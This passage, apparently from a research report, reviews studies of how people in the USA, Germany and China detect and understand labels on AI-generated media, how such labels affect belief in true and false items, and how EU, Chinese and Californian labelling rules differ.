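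Unlike trust and media literacy, this test gives the same pattern for individuals as for countries. People who solved more puzzles answered "human" less often in every medium, and the Chinese group solved the most and answered "human" least often for portraits and voices. But differences in scores can explain only part of the gap. For real portraits, the estimated effect was −0.22 in log-odds. Even on the generous assumption that every extra puzzle solved had that full effect, the one-puzzle difference between American and Chinese participants would account for only 4 or 5 of the 13 percentage points. Some of the difference in scores may come from education, because the Chinese sample was the best educated of the three.

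Solving the puzzles also did not make people better at telling real items from generated ones. People who did well on them caught more generated portraits but also rejected more real ones, so reflection seems to have made them more suspicious. More specific skills may help more. Frank and colleagues cite a study by Jones-Jang, Mortensen and Liu (2021) whose title says that information literacy helps people identify fake news, "but other literacies don't".

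Training trials also have to distinguish skill at spotting fakes from general suspicion. Frank and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Hwang, Ryu and Jeong in which media literacy education made people less willing to share deepfake videos, but people who had merely become wary of all videos would also share fewer deepfakes. Two trials described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, avoided this problem by also testing people on real images, and both found a gain in skill.

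The intelligence analysts' gain of 0.36 in d′ in 2026 would raise accuracy from 50% to about 57% for someone who starts by guessing, with no bias towards answering "real" or "generated". That gain is modest, but the largest gap in d′ between any two of the three countries in 2022, apart from German audio, was 0.24. The comparison is rough because the analysts and the survey participants judged different images. Still, it suggests that a single training session can change how well people tell generated images from real ones by more than the countries differed.

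## What label words and icons convey in different languages

When AI-generated media is labelled, differences between countries in how well people can detect it matter less than whether people understand the label. Their understanding depends on the label's words, its design and the language they read it in.

### Understanding a label

*Comprehension* means that a viewer correctly infers from the label how the item was made, and infers nothing more. It is separate from the label's effect on what she believes or shares. If the flood picture is labelled "AI-generated", a viewer who concludes that a generator produced it has understood the label, whether or not she believes the report. She has read too much into the label if she concludes that the flood never happened or that a machine also wrote the story, and too little if she thinks the editor only brightened a photograph.

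The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's labelling law, likewise treats labels as a way to inform people of an item's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

Researchers can test comprehension by describing various items and asking whether a term applies to each. For "AI-generated", the right answer is yes for every AI-made item and no for every human-made one, misleading or not. Researchers can then calculate d′ for a term, as they can for a person. In an invented example, people apply "AI-generated" to 85% of the AI-made items and 15% of the human-made ones, which gives a d′ of 2.07. They apply "edited" to 60% and 55%, which gives a d′ of 0.13, so viewers could learn almost nothing about AI use from that word. The measure also suits comparisons between countries, because a habit of answering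 yes to everything has little effect on it.

Asking people whether a label helped them is a weaker test, because people can feel informed and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, Americans found labels with the words "AI-generated" more helpful for understanding how an image was made than "False" (by 0.38 standard deviations) or "Misleading" (by 0.65). People's opinions of labels can also change. *AI labels in practice*, from the research centre CASA at Ruhr University Bochum, describes participants who found AI labels helpful at first but less so once they had to use them.

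### Nine terms in five countries

Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand tested label wording on more than 5,100 people in the USA, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, according to Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article. They gave each person one of nine terms at random, along with descriptions of 20 types of content, and asked which types the term applied to. The survey was in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, so the Indian participants presumably answered in English.

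| What people associated the term with | Terms |
|---|---|
| Content made with AI | "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated" |
| Potentially misleading content, whether or not AI made it | "deepfake", "manipulated" |
| Neither of these closely | "edited", "synthetic", "not real" |
| Opposite things in different languages | "artificial" |

Adding "AI" to "manipulated" moved the term from the second group to the first. The results were similar across age, gender, education, digital literacy and familiarity with AI.

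"Deepfake" is a poor label under EU law because people associate the word with deception, while its legal meaning is wider. Schwelle and Urban (2026), in *Leitfaden zu den KI-Kennzeichnungspflichten der EU*, a guide for members of the German photographers' association Freelens, explain that an image can legally be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives the example of a real photograph of an empty apartment with furniture added using AI. Labelling that photograph a "deepfake" would suggest fraud to many viewers.

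Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers associated it with automation. This is probably because the usual Chinese word for "artificial", *réngōng*, literally means "human work". It is the first half of the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, *réngōng zhìnéng*, but on its own it often means that a person did the job. For example, *réngōng* translation is translation by a human. A label that translated "artificial" word for word could therefore lead Chinese readers to think a person made the content, the opposite of what the regulator intended. Rand concluded that regulators can't assume a label that works in the USA will work elsewhere, and that they need to test labels in each country.

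The study can detect misreadings of that size but not smaller ones. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 113 people in each country judged each term, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for any one type of content. Participants also had time to think as they judged the terms against written descriptions, whereas someone scrolling past a picture may look at its label for only half a second.

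Germany was not among the five countries, so German speakers were not studied as a group. German has obvious equivalents for the terms that did well, such as *KI-generiert* for "AI-generated" (KI stands for *künstliche Intelligenz*). But the obvious Chinese equivalent of "artificial" failed, so the German terms need their own test.

### How much AI readers assume

People who connect "AI-generated" with AI may still misjudge how much of the work AI did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this in March 2024 with 3,003 people in the USA and the UK. Participants rated the accuracy of ten news headlines and their willingness to share them. Some headlines came from news outlets or fact-checking websites, and ChatGPT wrote the others by summarising the full text of human-written articles.

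A control group saw no labels. The other four groups saw the words "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" on ChatGPT's headlines, and three of those groups first read a definition of "AI-generated".

| What participants read beforehand | Effect of the label on ratings, on a six-point scale |
|---|---|
| No definition | 0.10 lower |
| Weak definition: a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |
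| Medium definition: a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant change |
| Strong definition: AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | 0.08 lower |

The unexplained label had about the same effect as the strong definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. That was wrong in this experiment, where ChatGPT had only rewritten headlines for articles by journalists. The result was less clear among Americans than in the whole sample, because only the weak definition differed significantly from no definition.

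In this argument, the evidence for what people understood is how the label affected them, but two groups can lower their ratings equally for different reasons. People who weren't given a definition may have been unsure what the label meant and rated the headlines lower to be safe.

Altay and Gilardi asked people what the label means, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the neutral point. People agreed most that AI wrote the whole article (5.11), and a little less strongly that the label covers smaller jobs such as summarising an article or writing a first draft (4.77). They tended to disagree that AI chose the topic (3.29). Readers thus seem to assume that AI wrote the text, though not necessarily that no journalist was involved. The claim in the paper's subtitle that people "assume full AI automation" is somewhat stronger than these answers support.

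The same people mostly wanted headlines labelled even when AI had done only part of the work. Their support averaged 5.77 out of 7 when AI had written the whole article and 5.09 for most other uses. If platforms used a single phrase for all these cases, it would appear on many lightly edited items, and readers would overestimate AI's role in them. Photographers made much the same complaint about Meta's "Made with AI" notice in 2024.

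A definition can correct the misunderstanding. People who read one generally understood the label as defined, but the researchers had quizzed them on the definition and then repeated it, which platforms are unlikely to do. In *Understanding AI transparency*, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) suggested to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the EU's AI law, that labels could explain how AI was used, what sources it drew on and which editorial standards apply. Each addition makes a label easier to interpret but harder to take in at a glance, and leaves more room for translation errors.

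### The European icons

The European icons separate degrees of AI use with one extra word. The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) divided content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". One of its sample icons distinguished the two by colour, so viewers would have had to learn what the colours meant. The second draft dropped these formal categories (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft*), but a similar distinction survived in the icons that accompany the final Code of June 2026.

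| Icon | When to use it | The Commission's example |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | AI was involved, or the publisher adds its own text or an interactive layer | A video with the words "voices generated with" in front of the icon |
| "AI GENERATED" | AI made the whole item, with no human-made elements or editorial control apart from the prompt | An AI-generated news summary |
| "AI MODIFIED" | Somebody used AI to change part of a human-made item | A photograph in which AI has replaced a face with a politician's |

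The Commission tested several designs on people in "several Member States". The tests covered noticeability and recognition, understandability, trust and how authentic the content seemed. People noticed all the designs readily, but designs with a clear text label, such as "modified", did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants said explicit text made it clearer what AI had done.

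In the Code, the European Commission reports improvements in noticeability and clarity, but on its website it claims better performance "across all measures" when text accompanied the basic icon. The difference matters because a label can change trust and perceived authenticity without people understanding it. For example, a design could make every picture seem less authentic while leaving viewers wrong about what AI did.

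In the Code, the Commission does not name the countries or give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, though it promises to publish the findings and methodology. So we don't know whether any Germans took part. The language of the test labels matters too, because "GENERATED" and "MODIFIED" are English words, and adding text helps only people who can read it.

Altay and Gilardi found that readers assume AI wrote all of a text labelled as AI-generated. That assumption is right when a publisher uses the label "AI GENERATED" correctly, only on texts that AI wrote and no editor checked. The same phrase could mislead readers on a social media platform with looser rules. Readers' understanding of a phrase may therefore be correct in one jurisdiction and wrong in another, even if the readers themselves do not differ.

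"AI MODIFIED" is vaguer, since it covers both the swapped face and the furnished apartment. A viewer learns that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. Sekwenz argues that disclosure should depend on whether AI has materially changed a person, an event, a statement or a piece of evidence. The Code encourages publishers to specify what AI changed, for example by noting that a face has been altered.

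That information is optional, as are the words "generated" and "modified". A publisher that displays only the letters "AI" meets the Code's design requirements, although the Commission's tests found that text made icons clearer.

### "AI", "KI" and the Chinese terms

The December 2025 draft of the Code allowed interim icons to use the abbreviation for AI in each country's language, such as "KI" in German or "IA" in French. The final Code requires the English letters "AI" unless a national language law rules out English. For sound recordings with no screen, the spoken notice may be in English or the language of the recording. A German podcast with a cloned voice could open with an English notice, although under the Code publishers should also consider how well their audience knows the language.

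Schwelle and Urban note that the AI Act itself does not require the English abbreviation "AI". They advise photographers that they can use "KI" on pictures used only in the German-speaking area, but that anyone who has signed the Code should use "AI". Germans may therefore see both abbreviations.

A single abbreviation keeps the label familiar when a picture is shared in another country, but people who know the technology only as "KI" may not understand it. The Commission could estimate the size of this problem by showing some Germans "AI" and others "KI" and asking each group how the picture was made. The added English words may be less of a barrier in Germany, because "generated" and "modified" resemble the German *generiert* and *modifiziert*. Where they are a barrier, a publisher can combine the basic icon with a German phrase, because the Code specifies the language of the abbreviation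 but not of the explanatory text.

"Modified" is probably also a better choice than "manipulated". The AI Act refers to "generated or manipulated" content, and its German version uses *manipuliert*. In the five-country study, "manipulated" without "AI" suggested deception. Germans may read *manipuliert* the same way, which would make the apartment photograph seem fraudulent.

China's labelling rules use a broader term. According to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), the 2025 *Measures for the Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* apply to text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information that AI has generated or synthesised. The Chinese title uses the full term *réngōng zhìnéng*, which avoids the problem with *réngōng* alone, followed by *shēngchéng* ("generate") and *héchéng* ("synthesise"). *Héchéng* is also an everyday word for a composite photograph, so some readers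 might think somebody had pieced together real pictures. People in the five-country study did not closely associate "synthetic" with AI, but that result pools several languages and may not hold for *héchéng*.

The letters "AI" are common in Chinese writing, while German newspapers usually write "KI". The English abbreviation the EU chose may therefore be more familiar to readers in China than to some readers in Germany.

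## What labels do to belief

A reader who understands the label "AI-generated" still has to decide whether to believe the item. An ideal label would make her doubt a fabricated scandal but not the true report of the flooded station, and it would not change how she judges unlabelled items. Researchers have tested labels in the USA, Germany and China, mostly by showing people mock social media posts with and without them. Labels on false images usually lower belief in those images a little. In some experiments, labels also lowered belief in true claims and made unlabelled false claims more convincing.

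### False images with a label

In late 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Most participants saw a label in a small banner below the image, and a control group saw none. All participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task to distract them from the label, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

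The researchers ran one experiment in October and another in December. They reported the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. With an effect of −0.25, about 60% of people who saw the post without a label believed it more than the average person who saw it with one.

| Label | Effect on belief, October 2023 | Effect on belief, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
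| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | about −0.23 |
| "Altered" | | about −0.17 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | |
| "False" | −0.23 | |
| "Misleading" | | about −0.21 |
| "Misleading" plus "altered" | | −0.28 |
| "Misleading" plus "AI-generated" | | −0.34 |

We calculated the figures marked "about" from the published averages. In December, the words "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief by 0.18 on average, across labels with and without a warning that the image could mislead people. The disclosure and the warning together had 0.10 less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Adding half of that 0.10 to the average gives the effect of the disclosure alone, about 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23. The same steps give the other two figures, and together they reproduce the published results for both combined labels.

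In December, a plain process label worked about as well as a plain harm label, though "Manipulated" had clearly done better than "AI-Generated" in October. Combining the two had the largest effect, but it was still modest. Wittenberg and colleagues expect labels to have less effect on real platforms, where people pay less attention to them.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan ran a similar test on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 mock Instagram posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. One of the fakes showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after a real fight. Participants rated whether the event in each image had taken place.

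One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a German label meaning either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 1, "AI-generated" lowered the ratings by 0.091 (0.27 standard deviations) and "Misleading" by 0.093 (0.28 standard deviations).

The "Misleading" label in the German experiment was a hybrid of a harm label and a process label, because the text that accompanied it also stated that the post contained media generated with AI. The experiment therefore shows only that adding a warning to an AI disclosure made almost no difference to these participants, not that process labels and harm labels work equally well.

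Lower belief did not always make people less willing to share a post. In the two American experiments, the estimated effects of the "AI-Generated" label on willingness to share were −0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations, neither distinguishable from zero. The "Manipulated" and "False" labels did reduce willingness to share in October. People share posts for reasons other than accuracy, such as amusement, so a label that only describes how an image was made may not slow the spread of a fake.

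A label also needs to be noticeable. Some of the American participants admitted they had missed the banner at first. For *Human or AI?* (2025), Lockhart and Tessono tested several label formats on 2,472 people in Canada in autumn 2024, using a mock version of Facebook. Small labels like those on real platforms had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. A label that covered the whole post until the user dismissed it significantly reduced exposure to the content, but no major platform used one.

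### Arguments and articles

Labels seem to have less effect on whether an argument persuades people. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author. All rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

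Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that rise by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasive effect. Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, so few had overlooked it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. The words "expert AI model" may have made the author sound more competent than a plain "AI-generated" would.

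Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) show in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* how much the answer can depend on the question. In mid-2024, they surveyed a random sample of 3,861 British adults rather than volunteers from an online panel. Participants read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) that was laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

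That notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced people's interest in the policy, but not their support for it. A regulator could therefore conclude that the label worked or that it had no effect, depending on whether it measured perceived accuracy or support for the policy.

The difference between pictures and arguments fits Fisher's distinction between photographs and prose. A label takes away the Mike Tyson picture's value as evidence, but readers can assess the reasons in an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it. News articles fall in between, because readers have to trust the reported facts.

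### True items with a label

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels also reduce belief in true posts, with 672 participants from the USA and 682 from the EU. Participants judged whether the claims in mock news posts were true or false. Half the claims were true, and AI-made images accompanied half of the true claims and half of the false ones.

One group saw no labels, and another saw the words "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image. For a third group, the researchers deliberately labelled some human-made images and left some AI images unlabelled.

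The percentages below show how often a typical participant would judge each kind of post to be true. They are calculated from the rounded odds ratios in the paper's statistical model, so they may be off by a percentage point or two.

| Post | Without labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 12% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% |
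| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% |

When Höltervennhoff and colleagues combined the two groups that saw labels, the changes in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the change in the last row was not.

Labels on AI images lowered belief in true claims by about 8 percentage points and in false claims by about 4. The odds of belief fell by almost the same proportion for both, roughly 30%. Participants seem to have discounted any claim with a labelled picture, whether or not the claim was true.

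As a result, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′ for truth, calculated as for generated images but with true and false claims, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is only just statistically significant.

Labels made participants more doubtful of claims with AI images and less doubtful of false claims with human-made images. They did not make participants more cautious overall, since the general tendency to answer "false" was the same with and without labels. Sandra Höltervennhoff, however, said that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate in their judgments", according to Koltermann (2026) in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*.

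It is uncertain how much labels reduce belief in real news. Even without labels, participants believed fewer than half of the true claims, probably because seeing many false claims made them suspicious. The true claims with AI images were also unusual, because the researchers could not find enough real examples and instead rewrote the captions of false posts from fact-checking sites to make them true. Few news organisations currently illustrate their stories with realistic AI images, so few true news reports would carry the label.

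Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may dislike AI content, or may see no good reason for a true story to need an AI picture. The second reason for doubt has some basis, because a site that reports a flood usually has a photograph of it, and the lack of one is weak evidence that something is wrong. Still, if the report is true, readers who doubt it for this reason believe it less than they should.

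The earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found a similar drawback for text, as the label lowered people's ratings of both true and false headlines. Results for text in China are harder to interpret. In spring 2024, researchers there showed 433 people eight health posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 had written the posts from articles on a rumour-debunking website. Four gave the correct information and four repeated the rumours. Each post appeared, at random, with or without a red notice saying the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

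On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts. The rise seems to have been about 0.7 points, based on the published coefficients. A label with this effect would be worse than no label, because it would make false health advice more convincing.

The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which lends false claims some authority, but also as cold, which makes explanations less convincing. A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of themselves. The researchers had kept only correct posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If uncertain people give ratings closer to the middle of the scale, they will rate correct posts lower and false posts higher, even if they do not find AI objective or cold.

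Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, found no such effect. They too recruited people in China in April 2024 from the same online platform and used short texts about health and food. Each of the 800 participants read a true and a false news item and a true and a false advertisement. Half of the participants saw a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI" on each text.

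On a seven-point scale, the average perceived accuracy of the false news item was 4.64 both with and without the label. For the true item it was 5.67 with the label and 5.68 without. The difference was no larger than 0.04 points for any of the four texts. Labels did make people a little less willing to share the true texts and a little more willing to share the false news, which is the same direction as in the Weibo-style experiment.

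The labels' wording and the experiments' design may explain why the results differ so much. "Detected" suggests that the author has been caught, while "Content generated by AI" is neutral. Each person in the Weibo-style experiment also saw posts with and without the notice, which would have made it stand out, whereas Li and Yang's participants saw labels on everything or on nothing.

Li and Yang recruited everyone for the group that saw labels before they began recruiting the group that didn't, so the two groups may have differed in ways that hid an effect. Their true texts were real articles and advertisements, so the label was probably wrong on those, although participants could not have known this.

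### Items without a label

Labels may also affect belief in unlabelled posts. If a platform marks some images as AI-generated, viewers may conclude that the rest are authentic. Wittenberg and colleagues call this an *implied authenticity effect*. The idea comes from a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, who put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines and found that people then believed the headlines without warnings slightly more.

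Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment mainly to look for this effect, so they labelled only three of the six AI images. People in the two groups with labels rated the unlabelled images 0.019 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people who saw no labels. That is 0.057 standard deviations, about one fifth of the direct effect of a label. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, the effect on unlabelled items was about a third as large as the direct effect.

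Whether this is harmful depends on which images people believed more. Belief in the real news photographs rose by 0.024 points, an improvement because the events in them had happened. Belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011 points, which could be due to chance. The German results are therefore better evidence for the harmless increase than for the harmful one, although Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to distinguish between the two.

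In an experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images made people more likely to believe *false* claims illustrated with human-made images, by about 4 percentage points. The old flood photograph with a new date would be an example. Measured in odds, this increase was about half as large as the decrease in belief in false claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

People may assume that the platform has labelled every false post, and so believe the unlabelled ones. Alternatively, labels may draw people's attention to AI and make them forget older forms of deception, such as misleading captions. If the first explanation is right, belief in true claims with human-made images should also have risen. It did rise slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, so Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results do not settle which explanation is right.

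Participants relied on the labels without fully trusting them. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none, and 48.9% thought some human-made images had been labelled by mistake. The group that saw deliberate labelling errors also relied on the labels. People therefore seem unlikely to stop using labels as a guide to truth just because they suspect the system makes mistakes.

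The effect may be weaker for text. Altay and Gilardi tested for it with news headlines and did not find it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that misleading images and misleading text may affect people differently.

Labelling authentic items as well might reduce this side effect. Pennycook and colleagues found that it disappeared when they put a "verified" label on some true headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "human-made" label in the same way, and YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose signed C2PA record confirms it. However, a real photograph with a false date would qualify for such a label, which might make it more convincing.

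### Do the effects differ by country?

Höltervennhoff and colleagues gave Americans and Europeans the same test and compared how labels affected the two groups. Two of the 12 effects they examined were stronger among Americans, but neither difference remained significant after they corrected for the risk that some of the 12 comparisons would show a difference by chance.

That comparison is weak evidence about Germany because the European participants came from many EU countries and took the survey in English. Also, 70% of them were under 35, compared with 38% of the Americans. Age could therefore create a difference between the two groups or hide a real difference between countries. Age may matter, because Gallegos and colleagues found that older Americans reacted worse to messages with an AI label than to messages with a human label.

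No other experiment in this section tested people in more than one of the three countries, so any other comparison has to combine separate studies. The results for the USA and Germany are close. The words "AI-generated" lowered belief in misleading images by 0.14 and about 0.23 standard deviations in the two American experiments, and by 0.27 in the German one. The largest gap between the two countries, 0.13, has a margin of error of about 0.18. The German experiment asked people directly whether the event had happened, while the Americans rated the post's claim after an unrelated task. That delay may have weakened the American effect.

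For China, separate studies tell us even less, because both Chinese experiments used text and the German one used images.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| USA | Lower belief in false posts (Wittenberg and colleagues) | No significant change in persuasion or perceived accuracy (Gallegos and colleagues) |
| Germany | Lower belief in false posts (Pawelczyk and colleagues) | Not tested here |
| China | Not tested here | No change in perceived accuracy (Li and Yang); correct posts less credible and false ones more credible (the Weibo-style experiment) |

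Labels appeared to affect Germans' responses to images but not Chinese people's responses to text. The American results suggest the same contrast between images and text within a single country. With no Chinese experiment on images and no German one on text, we cannot tell whether the German and Chinese results differ because of the country or the medium.

The researchers who ran the Weibo-style experiment argue that their unusual result arose because people in China are more positive about AI than people in the West, and so are readier to take an AI label as a sign of objectivity. This fits the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, in which Chinese participants were the most willing to trust AI. The experiment also gives some support, since participants with more negative attitudes to AI lowered their ratings of correct posts more when they saw the notice.

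However, that evidence compares people within China, and the results on trust and portraits showed that differences between individuals do not necessarily explain differences between countries. If attitudes to AI in China were the main cause, Li and Yang should have found the effect too. The gap between their results and those of the Weibo-style experiment is larger than the gap between the American and German results on images.

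The samples also make comparisons harder. Wittenberg and colleagues used quotas to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. The German participants had an average age of 31, and only 20 of the 877 were 55 or older. In Li and Yang's Chinese sample, 92% had at least an undergraduate education. Labels might affect older or less educated people differently, but the German sample had too few older people to show this, and the Chinese sample had too few less educated people.

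The effect of a label may also depend on when it is tested. Wang and colleagues gave some of their British participants a short explanation of generative AI before they read the article, and the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy less for them than for participants who got no explanation. If familiarity with AI generally weakens the effect of labels, the American results from 2023 may overstate that effect today. The larger German effect from 2025 does not suggest a decline, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show a trend.

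Combining more separate studies would not remove these problems, because each brings its own posts, wording, question and sample. Researchers would need to give the same test to comparable samples in all three countries, and the test would have to be large. Suppose that they want to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two countries in the effect of a label, and that each person rates one post. The estimate depends on four group averages, one with and one without the label in each country. With n people in each group, its standard error is √(4/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it must be about 2.8 times the standard error:

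2.8 × √(4/n) = 0.10, so n ≈ 3,100.

A study in two countries would need about 12,500 people, and a study in three would need almost 19,000. Asking each person to rate several posts would reduce these numbers. Participants in all three countries would also have to judge the same image and text posts, with labels that researchers had already tested for comprehension in each language.

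## What the EU, China and the USA require

Labelling laws determine who must mark or label an item, but none sets a target for what viewers should then believe. China's rules have the widest scope, from the company that builds a generator to the person who posts the result. The EU's rules, which apply directly in Germany, cover software companies and professional users. The USA has no general federal duty to label generated media. California has one of the most detailed state laws, but it now requires only a hidden mark.

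| | EU, including Germany | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Article 50 of the AI Act | Labelling Measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | AI Transparency Act |
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from generators already on the market | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; rewritten on 30 September 2026 |
| Machine-readable mark | Generator company | Generator company; platforms add their own data | Generator company |
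| Visible label | Professional users, for deepfakes and some text | Generator company and platform | Not required |
| Private users | Exempt | Must declare generated posts | No duty |
| Platforms | No labelling duty under the AI Act | Must check files and show notices | Must show origin data from 1 January 2027 |

The three sets of rules also differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code of Practice of 10 June is voluntary. In China, both the Measures and the accompanying technical standard are compulsory. Four government bodies issued the Measures together, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take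 Effect September 1* (2025).

California passed its law, SB 942, in 2024, with a start date of 1 January 2026. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms. Eight weeks after the law took effect, SB 1000 rewrote its main provisions, and the changes applied immediately.

### What counts as generated

In the EU, more kinds of content need a hidden mark than a visible label. A company that offers an AI generator must put a hidden mark on all synthetic audio, images, video and text, unless the AI only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists examples from the Commission, in which removing red eye needs no mark but replacing a face does. The boundary is not always clear, as Orrick lists converting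 a photograph to black and white among both the exempt and the non-exempt edits.

The AI Act requires the visible label on deepfakes and some published text. It defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include subjects that could plausibly exist. An altered image of two real footballers outside a stadium counts as a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The picture of the flooded station would almost certainly count, even though the flood happened, because readers would take it for a photograph.

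Whether something "falsely appears" authentic depends partly on who will see it. Publishers must consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children, older people and people who know little about AI. A picture that would deceive only these groups may still be a deepfake. The same picture could therefore need a label on a general news site but not in a newsletter for image editors. In principle, the test could also give different results in different countries, although the guidelines do not mention national differences in people's ability to detect AI-generated media.

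California's definition leaves less room for judgement. Its law covers images, video and audio that a generator created or altered, except by a "minor modification". The text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), lists these modifications, which include cropping, resizing, sharpening, removing noise and changing brightness, contrast or colour. The law does not require a mark on text.

China's Measures, by contrast, also cover text. They require the visible label for services that could confuse the public, such as those that imitate a person's writing or voice, swap faces, or otherwise generate or significantly change content. All three systems use process-based labels or marks, which apply whether or not the content is true.

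### The mark that people cannot see

The three jurisdictions agree most closely on the machine-readable mark. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to marking content that circulates online with both signed metadata and a watermark, as the draft Code proposed. Text pasted into a chat or a web page has no file to hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, or no mark if it is shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Companies must also offer a way to check whether an item carries their mark, usually for free.

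California requires similar information. The mark must identify the company, the generator and its version, the date and time, and the individual item. It must also show whether the generator created or altered the item. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is technically feasible. The company must also provide a free tool that reads the mark.

The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the academics who chaired the EU working group on marking as calling the EU's rules "aligned" with California's. They said this before SB 1000, but the comparison still holds for the hidden mark, which that bill kept and in some ways strengthened.

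China requires the mark in the file's metadata, under Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another translation of the labelling Measures. The metadata must state that the content is synthetic and give the provider's name or code and a number for the item. China encourages watermarks but does not require them. When somebody uploads the item, the platform adds its own name or code and another number, so the file also records where it has been published. The EU and California want a mark to show how an item was made, while China also wants it to help trace the item.

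The rules on removing marks also differ. Article 10 of China's Measures forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. The EU's Article 50 contains no such ban. Under the Code, companies ban tampering in their terms of use, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), so the rule binds users by contract. From January 2027, California's 2025 amendment bars platforms from knowingly removing standard origin data.

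### Visible labels and their exceptions

In the EU, the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, must add the visible label. The news site must therefore label its flood picture, even if the software company has already marked the file. The label must be clear and appear by the time a person first sees the picture. A notice only in the terms of use or the end credits is not enough. Deployers outside Europe have the same duty if they direct their deepfakes to people in the EU or post them on the open internet.

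If a deepfake is evidently part of an artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a cinema could put the notice at the entrance. The European Commission wants this lighter rule read strictly. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary label applies.

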